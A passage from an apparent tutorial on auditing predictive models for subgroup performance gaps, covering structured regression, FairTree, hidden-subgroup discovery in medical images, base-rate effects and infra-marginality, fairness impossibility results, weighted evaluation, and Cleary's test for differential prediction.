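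Simple partial pooling would move the score for those six women towards the average for all patients. Structured regression also uses what the data show about other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. In its basic form, the model is

group's accuracy = baseline + race effect + age effect + gender effect + group's own effect

Herlihy and colleagues used 42 such effects: 4 for race, 4 for age, 2 for gender and 32 for the individual groups. They added 7 explanatory variables, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays. They then fitted the model with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large effects, by minimising

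Σ (predicted score − observed score)² / (standard error)² + λ × (sum of the absolute effects)

Dividing by the squared standard error gives noisy scores less influence. A λ of zero reproduces the raw scores, and a very large λ gives every group the same weighted average. The researchers chose a value in between by repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest.

To test the method against known answers, they treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the whole population. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate the true performance, in each group, of a model predicting readmission within 30 days. Across six performance measures, structured regression had substantially lower error than the raw scores, and the improvement was greatest in groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler pooling methods did about as well, so most of the gain seems to come from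 pooling and not from the regression. One of these methods, empirical Bayes, uses the weighting formula from the example above and was marginally better for large groups.

The regression has a clearer advantage for confidence intervals. Ordinary bootstrap intervals are too narrow for lasso estimates, so the researchers used a bootstrap designed for the lasso. These intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but they contained the true value too rarely.

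Evaluators can also compare regressions with and without certain effects to see which characteristics matter. In the diabetes data, accuracy varied with race, age and gender even after adjusting for the explanatory variables. The share of readmitted patients the model missed did not vary detectably, but the intervals were so wide that the researchers called the result inconclusive.

They also reanalysed the speech recognition data mentioned earlier, which contained 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, the errors seemed to depend on combinations of race and gender (p < 0.001). When they averaged the clips for each speaker, they found evidence that race and gender each had an effect, but not that the combination had a further one.

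Structured regression can still hide a failure confined to one small group, which is the main risk of pooling. If the model failed only for Hispanic women over 80, the failure could appear only in that group's own effect, and with six patients the penalty would usually shrink that effect to almost nothing.

### Searching for groups with FairTree

All these methods need a list of groups. *FairTree*, by the psychometrician Rudolf Debelak, instead searches for groups in which a model's errors differ. It adapts a method from his field for finding test-takers for whom the relative difficulty of the questions differs.

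The search starts from the residuals, which are the predictions minus the true values. To check for a pattern by age, the algorithm sorts people from youngest to oldest and subtracts the average residual from each person's residual. It then adds up the results one person at a time. With n people and a standard deviation of s, the statistic after k people is

W(k) = (sum of the first k centred residuals) / (s√n)

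If the errors are unrelated to age, this sum fluctuates around zero. If the predictions are too low for young people, it falls steadily until all the young people have been counted, then climbs back. The test uses the sum's greatest distance from zero, which exceeds 1.358 by chance 5% of the time in large samples.

For example, suppose 400 people have residuals with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the residuals of the youngest 100 average 0.25 lower than everyone else's. After 100 people, the sum is −18.75 and W is −18.75/(0.5 × 20), or about −1.9. The result is significant, so the algorithm splits the sample at that age and repeats the search in each part, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of characteristics.

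The critical value accounts for every possible age cut-off, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one and risk being misled by a poor choice. When Debelak added a constant error to a census model's predictions for people under 25, grouping ages by decade made the change appear at 35.

A second test applies the same procedure to the squared residuals to check whether prediction errors are more scattered for some people than for others. If the first test found a break, the algorithm centres the residuals separately on each side of it, so a shift in the average is not mistaken for extra scatter.

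In simulations with no real differences, the first test raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 4.6% of runs, within the intended 5%. Its power depended heavily on group size. When a constant error of 0.25 affected a minority in a sample of 500, the test detected the error in 32% of runs if the minority had 50 members and in 91% if it had 100. The test could also attribute errors to the wrong characteristic. When gender and topic were correlated in simulated essay scores but only topic affected the errors, the algorithm always found a problem but identified topic as the source in only 66% of runs.

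Debelak calls a result from the first test "bias" and one from the second "variance", and suggests that variance is often a sign of insufficient or low-quality data. The second test can't establish this, because it measures the spread of one trained model's residuals, which mixes irreducible noise with the effects of scarce training data. Measuring variance in the statistical sense requires training the model on more than one sample.

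Noise alone can produce a significant result. In the census data described earlier, Chen and colleagues estimated that men's incomes were harder to predict than women's, a difference that more training cases would not remove. With yes-or-no outcomes, the spread of the residuals also depends on the base rate. If a model gave everyone in the screening table their group's base rate as a risk score, the average squared residual would be 0.16 in group A and 0.25 in group B, whatever the amount of training data. The simulations also don't show whether a significant result comes from scarce data, because Debelak drew the errors from distributions with a chosen spread and did not train any models on scarce data.

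The cumulative-sum method can also misclassify the faults it detects. In the census test, Debelak added random noise for people who worked more than 55 hours a week, as well as the constant error for the young. The method detected the two faults but classified each as both bias and variance, probably because tiny differences become statistically significant in a sample of about 9,000.

### Hidden groups in medical images

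FairTree can search only recorded characteristics, but medical images may also differ in ways that nobody has recorded, such as the equipment used or the patient's position. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups with such unrecorded differences in chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They used a general-purpose image model to describe each image numerically, and combined these descriptions with the predictions of the medical model they were auditing. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups.

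To check the method, Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, so that both appeared more often on images showing disease. The algorithm had no labels showing which images had the marks, but it found groups that matched them and estimated the model's accuracy in each group close to the true value.

In the unaltered X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. In one group of 738 skin images, the model classified only 5% correctly. Just 17 of those lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were false alarms.

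The follow-up study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, compared the discovered groups with 17 groups based on recorded information such as age, race and camera angle. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across the recorded groups and from 61% to 92% across the discovered ones. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 discovered groups differed significantly in accuracy from the rest of the images.

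Some of the gaps arise from how the algorithm forms the groups. It uses the medical model's own predictions, so it can group together images that the model has flagged. Such a group will have high sensitivity and low specificity whoever the patients are. This probably explains much of the extreme result reported earlier, where the model flagged nearly everyone in one group, since positive predictions were the only feature that distinguished that group. A hospital could still send such images to a specialist for review, but the group is weak evidence that the model fails for a particular kind of patient.

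Another group on which the model performed poorly contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggested a more specific problem. The researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. That comparison used only 200 images, so the improvement is uncertain.

Any search for groups with low accuracy tends to pick out those that had bad luck in the sample. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, used singly or in pairs, define 200 groups. If each had 100 cases and a true accuracy of 85%, the worst would score roughly 75% by chance, and new cases from that group would average 85%. A Bonferroni correction therefore needs to account for every group searched, not just the ones reported.

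To confirm a discovered group, evaluators should therefore fix its definition and then measure performance on cases that played no part in the search. Both imaging studies formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. The skin lesion study also kept each patient's images in a single set, so that the same person could not help both to define a group and to confirm it. For unordered categories such as occupation, FairTree similarly uses half the data to rank the categories and the other half to test them. When it splits on age, the critical value accounts for the search over cut-offs, but the gap measured at the chosen cut-off will still tend to be too large unless the evaluator remeasures it on new cases.

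## Separating base rates from model error

An accuracy gap too large to be due to chance may still come from the mix of people in each group. A short formula splits the gap into the part due to base rates and the part due to the model's error rates.

### The accuracy formula

A screening model is right about the sick people it flags and the healthy people it clears. The sick make up a share of the group equal to the base rate, and the model catches a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Everyone else is healthy, and the model clears a fraction of them equal to its specificity. Adding the two gives

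accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

Accuracy is therefore an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each outcome is, as *Mind your prevalence!* points out. In the screening table, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 95% in both groups, but the base rate is 20% in group A and 44% in group B:

Group A: 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 95% = 90%

Group B: 0.44 × 70% + 0.56 × 95% = 84%

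The different base rates produce the whole six-point gap. If 20% of group B had the disease, the model would be 90% accurate for them too. Balanced accuracy, which sets the base rate to 50% for everyone, is 82.5% in both groups.

Accuracy gaps between groups usually reflect both base rates and model error. In the chest X-ray data from *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, accuracy was 87% for white patients and 83% for Black patients. The model detected a larger share of enlarged hearts among Black patients (60% against 43%) but correctly cleared a smaller share of healthy ones (89% against 94%). These figures imply base rates of roughly 14% for white patients and 21% for Black patients. At a base rate of 14%, accuracy for Black patients would be about 85%, so the difference in base rates accounts for around half of the gap. If both groups had a base rate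 above about 23%, the same error rates would make the model more accurate for Black patients, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which group the model serves better.

The base rate in a test set may also differ from the population's. Suppose the developers recruited group A through routine screening and group B through a hospital clinic. The 44% base rate would then partly reflect recruitment, and the accuracy gap might shrink or vanish when the model screened the general public.

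### Error rates also depend on risk

A model's sensitivity and specificity can change with the base rate, although the formula can make them look fixed. Advanced cases of a disease are easier to catch than mild ones. Where the disease is rarer, a larger share of the people who have it tend to be borderline cases, and a larger share of healthy people tend to be clearly healthy. Doctors call the result the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare.

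The psychometricians Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) proved a version of this in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*. They consider a test with measurement invariance, meaning that people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. Anyone whose true ability is above a certain level is suitable, and the selectors accept anyone whose score is above a single cut-off. If the groups differ in average ability, the test's sensitivity and specificity will generally differ between them too.

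A small example from the paper shows why. Everyone in it is suitable, with an ability of either 1 or 2, and the cut-off is 0. Each person's score is their ability plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise pushes 16% of people with an ability of 1 below the cut-off, but only 2% of people with an ability of 2. These chances are the same in both groups. In the lower-ability group, however, 80% of people have an ability of 1, and in the higher-ability group only 20% do. The shares of suitable people whom the test wrongly rejects are

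Lower-ability group: 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 13%

Higher-ability group: 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 2% ≈ 5%

Sensitivity is therefore about 87% in one group and 95% in the other, even though any two people of equal ability face the same risk of rejection. The paper calls this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes when the subgroups are combined.

When groups' abilities follow bell curves with the same spread, the proof covers all four common measures. The group with the higher average has higher sensitivity, and a larger share of its accepted members are suitable. The group with the lower average has higher specificity, and a larger share of its rejected members are unsuitable. In simulations with averages one standard deviation apart, sensitivity differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of accepted people who were suitable differed by as much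 as 20 percentage points when the test was unreliable.

Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected part of this work in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*. When the groups also differ in spread, the original paper reversed the inequalities for specificity and for correct rejections. The relevant quantity is the distance from a group's average to the ability cut-off, divided by the group's spread. The original paper suggested it was the ratio of the average to the spread, which appeared only because the proof set the cut-off at zero. The result for groups with equal spreads stands, and Heesen and Romeijn extended it to many distributions besides the bell curve and to any test that people of higher ability are more likely to pass.

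Given these results, the equal error rates in the screening table do not by themselves show that the model treats equally sick people the same way in both groups. Suppose severity follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, everyone above a certain severity has the disease, and the model's score is severity plus noise. A model with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity at group A's base rate of 20% would then have a sensitivity of about 77% and a specificity of about 92% at group B's base rate of 44%. Group B's actual figures are 70% and 95%, so the model may be missing people in group B whom it would catch if they belonged to group A. The sample is too small to tell, because the 95% interval for group B's sensitivity runs from about 61% to 79%, which includes 77%.

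Using a different cut-off for each group could equalise sensitivity, but the model would then treat people with the same score differently. Borsboom and his colleagues favour making the test more precise near the cut-off, where most mistakes happen. This narrows the differences between groups without separate cut-offs.

### Infra-marginality

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to detect discrimination in human decisions. Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If searches of black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, police may be searching black drivers on weaker evidence. The test has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024).

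Comparing success rates across groups can mislead. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagine that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time, even though the officers applied the same threshold to both groups. Discrimination would mean applying different thresholds, but the success rate is an average over everyone searched, so it also depends on how far above the threshold they are, a problem known as infra-marginality.

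The problem can hide discrimination as well as make it appear where there is none. The researchers analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which on Becker's test suggests bias against white drivers. The researchers then estimated the search thresholds at a 6% chance of contraband for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. Across all 100 departments, the average thresholds were 7% for black drivers and 15% for white drivers.

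Many combinations of thresholds and risks could produce the same search rates and success rates, so the estimates rely on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions and how they vary between departments. For example, if officers search more readily at night and also stop more black drivers then, the estimated thresholds could differ by race even without discrimination.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extended the argument to the error rates of algorithms. They modelled the risk of violent reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With a single threshold of 25% risk, the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged) was much higher for black defendants. Yet the model was slightly better at telling reoffenders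 from non-reoffenders among black defendants. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants.

The researchers then deliberately made the model's predictions for black defendants worse by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving each merged set its average score. The false positive rate fell as the predictions got worse, and it matched the rate for white defendants when the AUC had dropped to 0.57 (0.5 is no better than guessing). A higher false positive rate can mean that a group faces a lower threshold or that more of its members are at high risk, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

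### What cannot be equal at once

When base rates differ, some measures have to differ too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation for any system that sorts people into flagged and not flagged. Here p is the base rate, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

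The formula implies that if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, their false positive rates and sensitivities cannot both be equal. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a system that never produces a false positive.

In the screening table, the two groups have equal error rates, so their PPVs must differ. Of the people the model flags, 78% in group A and 92% in group B have the disease. To lower group B's PPV to 78% at the same sensitivity, the model would have to falsely flag about 16% of the group's healthy members instead of 5%.

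This result became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive values was bound to have unequal error rates.

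Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in a group with a given score, the share who have the outcome equals that score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
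- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of everyone else, the same in both groups. Then

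p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one base rate satisfies this equation for given values of x and y, so two groups with different base rates cannot both satisfy it. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. The paper also proves that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

When groups have different base rates and predictions are imperfect, at least one of these measures will always differ between the groups. A difference in one measure is therefore not enough to establish a fault in the model.

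Heesen and Romeijn observe that both computer-science results rest on Bayes' theorem, and that the computer scientists seem to have reached them without knowing of the psychometric work. Borsboom and his colleagues make the further assumption that their test works equally well at every level of ability, which lets them say which group will have the higher rate on each measure.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

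To find the cause of an accuracy gap, an evaluator needs some idea of how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues sort the possibilities with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The inputs may cause the outcome, as smoking and age affect the chance of a later heart attack, or the outcome may cause the inputs, as a disease produces the shadows on a scan. The graphs link group membership to the inputs or the outcome through unrecorded factors that are more common in one group, rather than treating membership as a cause in itself.

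When the inputs cause the outcome, groups can differ in two simple ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between groups, but people with the same inputs have the same risk. One group might be older, with 70-year-olds equally at risk in both. Under outcome shift, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, but people with the same inputs have different risks depending on their group, perhaps because members of one group more often work with a harmful chemical that nobody recorded.

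When the outcome causes the inputs, the simple cases are label shift and presentation shift. Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Under presentation shift, it is equally common in both groups but looks different, as when they tend to have different symptoms. Two further graphs combine the simple cases in each causal direction.

Each graph determines which variable, if any, explains a gap in performance. A variable explains the gap if the gap disappears when the groups have the same distribution of that variable. The candidates are the model's inputs, the true outcome and the model's score.

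| How the groups differ | Model that doesn't use group membership | Best possible model that does |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs (also the score, if the model is the best possible) | Inputs or score |
| Label shift | Outcome | Score |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a combination | None of the three | Score |

Under label shift, sick people have the same distribution of inputs in both groups, and so do healthy people. A model that uses only those inputs will have the same sensitivity and the same specificity in both groups, and base rates will explain any gap in accuracy. The screening table fits this pattern. But label shift is a strong assumption. If sick people in group B are more severely ill on average, as in the bell-curve example, their inputs will differ from those of sick people in group A, and comparing people with the same diagnosis will not remove the whole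 difference.

Under covariate shift, comparing people with the same inputs removes the gap, because they have the same risk and receive the same score. Knowing a person's group would not improve the predictions either, but in the other cases it usually would, so an evaluator can check by training the model with and without group membership.

If people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group, the accuracy gap is explained by differences in how scores are distributed within the groups. This condition needs a separate test. The best possible model with access to group membership always meets it, and its remaining accuracy gaps arise because one group has more people whose risk is close to 50%, for whom any model will often be wrong.

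### Weighted evaluation

When the control variable has only two values, such as whether a person has the disease, an evaluator can compare the groups by hand. Inputs such as age, income and blood pressure have too many combinations to compare this way. Weighted evaluation handles them by reweighting the test cases so that the groups have the same mix of these inputs.

The method of Pfohl and colleagues compares each group with the whole test population, reweighted to resemble that group. The evaluator chooses a control variable V and trains a second model to estimate, from V alone, the probability that a case belongs to the group. That probability is the case's weight:

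weight = P(group | V)

Cases typical of the group count for a lot, and untypical ones for little. The evaluator then calculates the weighted performance of the whole population, M, and subtracts it from the group's own performance:

T = group's performance − M

In the screening table, with disease as the control variable, simple counts give the weights for group B. It supplies 110 of the 910 sick people, so each sick person in the test set has a weight of 110/910, or about 0.121. It supplies 140 of the 3,340 healthy people, whose weight is about 0.042. The model was right about 637 of the sick and 3,173 of the healthy, so

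M = (637 × 110/910 + 3,173 × 140/3,340) / 250 = 84%

Before weighting, accuracy in the whole population was 89.6%. After weighting it equals group B's own accuracy, and T is zero.

If T is clearly different from zero, V does not explain the gap. T tests the hypothesis that, among people with the same V, scores and outcomes are unrelated to group membership. When V is the inputs and the model doesn't use group membership, the hypothesis is that people with the same inputs have the outcome equally often in every group.

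T also depends on the size of the group, because the whole population includes the group. If the model had caught only 66 of group B's 110 sick people, T would be about −3.9 points for group B but only +0.2 for group A, which makes up 94% of the test set. A small T for the majority therefore doesn't show that the groups are alike.

Weighting the group to resemble the whole population, instead of the reverse, is possible but less stable. The weights would be 1/P(group | V), so a few untypical members with tiny probabilities could dominate the result. The method used here avoids this because its weights are probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

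Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer another solution, on which Pfohl and colleagues built. They wanted to know why models do worse in new places. A model trained on census data to predict employment in West Virginia, for example, was right 70% of the time on its training population and 61% of the time in Maryland. Their method reweights both populations to a shared one, made up of the kinds of people common in both. With a and b for how common a kind of person is in each population, its share of the shared population is proportional to

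a × b / (a + b)

The difference in error then splits into three parts, which applied to groups A and B are

1. the change in error when moving from group A's own mix to the shared mix, using group A's outcomes
2. the difference in error between the groups within the shared mix
3. the change in error when moving from the shared mix to group B's own mix, using group B's outcomes

The three parts add up to the whole gap and call for different remedies. A large middle part means similar people in the two groups have different outcomes, so the developers may need better inputs or new data from group B. A large last part means the model does badly on kinds of people who are common in group B but rare in group A, so collecting more data on them may help. The researchers acknowledge that the split between the first and last parts is somewhat arbitrary.

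All these comparisons need overlap between the groups. If the inputs predict almost perfectly which group a person belongs to, there are hardly any similar people to compare across groups. Controlling for the inputs will then appear to explain any gap, whatever its cause. This can happen with rich inputs such as medical images, so an evaluator should check how well the inputs predict group membership before trusting a T near zero.

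### Results on simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data, where they knew how the groups differed. For each type of shift, they trained models on 50,000 cases and tested them on 20,000. Controlling for the inputs removed the gap only under covariate shift or when the groups barely overlapped. Controlling for the outcome removed it only under label shift, and only if the model had no access to group membership. Using group membership improved predictions in every setting except covariate shift and low overlap.

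These results match the theory, but the conditions were favourable, with one input, two groups and large test sets. The researchers also estimated the weights but calculated the confidence intervals as if the weights were known. Errors in the weights could matter much more in a group of a few hundred people with dozens of inputs.

The researchers then analyzed census survey data from California, for which nobody knows the true causal graph. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The base rate ranged from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for white people. Race and ethnicity added little to the predictions, and controlling for inputs such as age, education, occupation and working hours accounted for much of the difference in performance. The groups differed mostly in these inputs, and people with similar inputs had fairly similar outcomes.

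The health insurance task described earlier gave a different result. Base rates ranged from 29% for Asian people to 51% for Black people, and controlling for the inputs generally did not explain the differences between groups, so people with the same recorded characteristics were insured at different rates depending on race and ethnicity. However well a model used the existing inputs, it would also need group membership, or whatever unrecorded factors lay behind the difference, to account for it.

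The smallest group in the income data combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, with 8,910 people out of about 950,000. The model's scores for this group did not match its outcomes as well as they should have. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group was underrepresented.

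### A poor model can pass

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that weighted evaluation can show which differences between groups a performance gap is associated with, but not whether a better model would have the same gap. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership will pass an evaluation that controls for the inputs, even if the model is bad, because it performs the same on similar people in both groups.

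Suppose a model is right about 95% of people under 60 and 70% of people over 60, whatever their group. In group A, 80% of people are under 60, and in group B only 30% are. Accuracy is then 90% in group A and 77.5% in group B. Controlling for age removes the whole gap of 12.5 points. But the model may do badly on older people only because its developers trained it mostly on younger ones. If a better model could be right about 90% of the over-60s, the gap would shrink to 2.5 points, so 10 of the points attributed to age were avoidable.

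The base-rate calculation has the same ambiguity. The screening model is less accurate for group B because group B has more sick people and the model misses 30% of sick people in both groups. Raising sensitivity to 95% in both groups would close the gap without changing the base rates. An evaluator who has traced a gap to the mix of cases should next ask why the model does badly on the cases that are more common in one group. Training a stronger model, or a separate one for each group, can help answer this if there is enough data to train it well.

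### Adjusting for the effects of injustice

Critics object that adjusting for differences between groups can hide injustice. Groups often differ in health, income or arrest records because of how society has treated them. If an evaluator adjusts for such a difference and the gap disappears, the result may seem to rule out bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans in neighbourhoods where many minority families lived. An analysis that compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the lenders used the neighbourhood to discriminate.

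Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past social and economic discrimination produced differences in reoffending rates between groups. They argue, however, that this does not make estimates of a person's present risk inaccurate, and that changing the scores to equalise error rates need not lead to better policy. They consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately describing an existing difference, even if policymakers ought to reduce that difference by other means.

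The reply is sound for diagnosis. If group B has more disease because its members breathe worse air, the disease is still real, and a model that predicted a lower rate would miss sick people. Knowing that base rates cause the gap helps people focus on cleaner air or a more sensitive test rather than look for a fault in how the model treats group B.

Adjusting for differences between groups doesn't fix the redlining analysis, because the control variable was part of the conduct under examination. It also doesn't help when the recorded outcomes are wrong. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, adjusting for recorded arrests treats that distortion as a real difference in base rates. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the data are unbiased and that accurate prediction for every group serves the goals of fairness, and they leave open when those assumptions are justified.

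Evaluators should therefore choose control variables for a stated reason, before seeing which ones make the gap disappear, and report the gap with and without the adjustment. The adjusted gap helps locate the cause, while the unadjusted gap describes what people experience. In the screening example, base rates account for the entire gap, but the model still gives a wrong result to 16 of every 100 people in group B and 10 of every 100 in group A.

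## Testing whether the same score predicts the same outcome

Differences in base rates account for the whole accuracy gap in the screening table, but a flag may still indicate a different level of risk in each group. If it does, a doctor who assumes the same risk for everyone flagged will misjudge the risk of people in at least one group. Psychometricians call such a difference differential prediction and have tested for it since the 1960s.

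### Cleary's study of the SAT

In the early 1960s, researchers disagreed about whether the SAT, a US college entrance test, predicted the grades of Black students at integrated colleges. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) defined bias in a way that could be tested with data. The method fits one regression line that predicts college grades from test scores for all students together. The test is biased with respect to a group if the line's predictions are consistently too high or too low for that group's members. Later writers usually cite the journal version, published in 1968.

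Cleary had trouble finding suitable colleges because administrators and teachers tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and some colleges turned out to have too few for the analysis. She settled on three. The first was a state-supported college in the east with about 5,000 male students and no record of their race, so two people independently judged it from the students' identification photographs. A third person settled disagreements, and a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, served as a check. Cleary compared the Black students with a random sample of white students, and also with white students in the same year and curriculum, so that a difference in courses wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in prediction.

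At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third college, in the southwest, the lines did differ significantly, and the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so the test was slightly biased in their favour there. Cleary drew no general conclusion because the three colleges did not represent the full range of colleges in the United States.

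### Comparing regression lines

The modern version of Cleary's procedure fits three equations to the same data. With group coded as 1 for group B and 0 for group A, they are

1. outcome = b₀ + b₁ × score
2. outcome = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group
3. outcome = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

The first equation gives everyone the same line. The second gives the groups parallel lines, separated by b₂ at every score. The third lets the slopes differ too, so an extra point on the test can change the predicted outcome more in one group than in the other.

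Suppose group A's college grades follow the line 1.0 + 0.02 × score. If group B's line is 0.8 + 0.02 × score, the intercepts differ, and group A's line predicts grades 0.2 too high for everyone in group B. If group B's line is instead 1.6 + 0.01 × score, the slopes differ and the lines cross at a score of 60. Group A's line then predicts grades 0.2 too low for members of group B who score 40 and 0.2 too high for those who score 80. These errors could cancel out across the whole group, in which case a check of the average error alone would miss them.

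The evaluator tests the slopes first, by checking whether the third equation fits clearly better than the second. If it does, the difference in intercepts is hard to interpret, because it is the gap at a score of zero, which perhaps nobody gets. In the crossing example, group B's intercept is 0.6 higher even though its high scorers do worse. If the slopes don't clearly differ, the evaluator compares the second equation with the first to test the intercepts. As with other tests on small groups, the evaluator should report the interval for b₃ as well as the test result.

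Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, propose choosing the equation that would best predict new cases. A convenient guide is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which lower is better:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × number of fitted quantities

The AIC combines the log-likelihood, which measures how well an equation fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. In the paper's simulations, selecting by AIC generally led to the same equation as testing directly on fresh data.

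Most early studies after Cleary's found small differences in intercepts and none in slopes, with the common line overpredicting the performance of Black students. A study of students who entered college between 2006 and 2008 again found overprediction for Black students. Researchers still dispute how far the pattern generalises. A 2016 reanalysis of 29,734 Black and 304,372 white students in 247 samples found that the differences varied between colleges by more than sample size and other statistical artefacts could explain. A 2022 study using another measure concluded that the bias is small and consists of overprediction. For Hispanic job applicants, researchers disagree about whether tests overpredict or underpredict performance. The 2010 simulations by Aguinis and colleagues suggested that Cleary's procedure tends to miss differences in slope and to find differences in intercept that don't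 exist, partly because test scores are unreliable.

### Logistic regression and calibration curves

A straight line suits outcomes such as grades, but for an outcome that is either present or absent, such as a disease, it could predict a probability below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the outcome is present to the probability that it is absent. The three equations and the order of the tests stay the same.

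Most AI models give their scores as probabilities. The evaluator can convert each score to log-odds and use that as the predictor in a separate regression for each group. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 mean that the scores match the outcomes. A slope below 1 means that high scores are too high and low scores are too low. Models that have learned from too few cases often show this pattern, so a low slope in only one group is a reason to suspect that the model had too little training data for that group.

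A calibration curve shows the same thing without assuming a particular shape. The evaluator sorts each group's members into bands by score and plots the share who have the outcome in each band. If the groups' curves coincide, the same score predicts the same outcome, even if the scores are off by the same amount in both groups. Relabelling the scores for everyone can correct a shared error, but if the curves diverge, no single relabelling will suit both groups.

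Plotting the curves is useful whether or not the regression shows a group difference. If the true relation between score and outcome doesn't follow the shape a logistic regression assumes, and the groups score in different ranges, the regression can show a group difference that comes only from the poor fit. Small groups also make the curves less precise. Splitting group B into five score bands would leave 50 people in each, and an outcome rate near 50% in a band of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points.

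### What a flag means in each group

The screening table records flags instead of scores, but a flag is a score with two values, so the procedure still works.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 720 | 84 |
| of these, have the disease | 78% | 92% |
| People not flagged | 3,280 | 166 |
| of these, have the disease | 7% | 20% |

Someone in group B is more likely to be ill than someone in group A with the same result. The difference is about 14 percentage points for one result and 13 for the other, each with a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A single rule for both groups would use the overall shares of people who are ill, 79% of those with a flag and 8% of those without one. It would predict about 80 cases in group B, which has 110. By Cleary's definition, the flag underpredicts for group B, although its sensitivity and specificity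 are the same in both groups.

Fitting the second logistic equation gives

log-odds of disease = −2.54 + 3.79 × flag + 1.15 × group

For the same flag result, the odds of disease are about 3.1 times as high in group B as in group A (95% interval 2.2 to 4.5). Adding group to the model lowers the AIC by about 34, and then adding the product of flag and group raises it by 2, so the groups differ in intercept but not in slope. The intercepts differ because the base rates of 44% and 20% differ by a factor of 3.1 in odds, and a flag with equal error rates in both groups leaves that factor unchanged.

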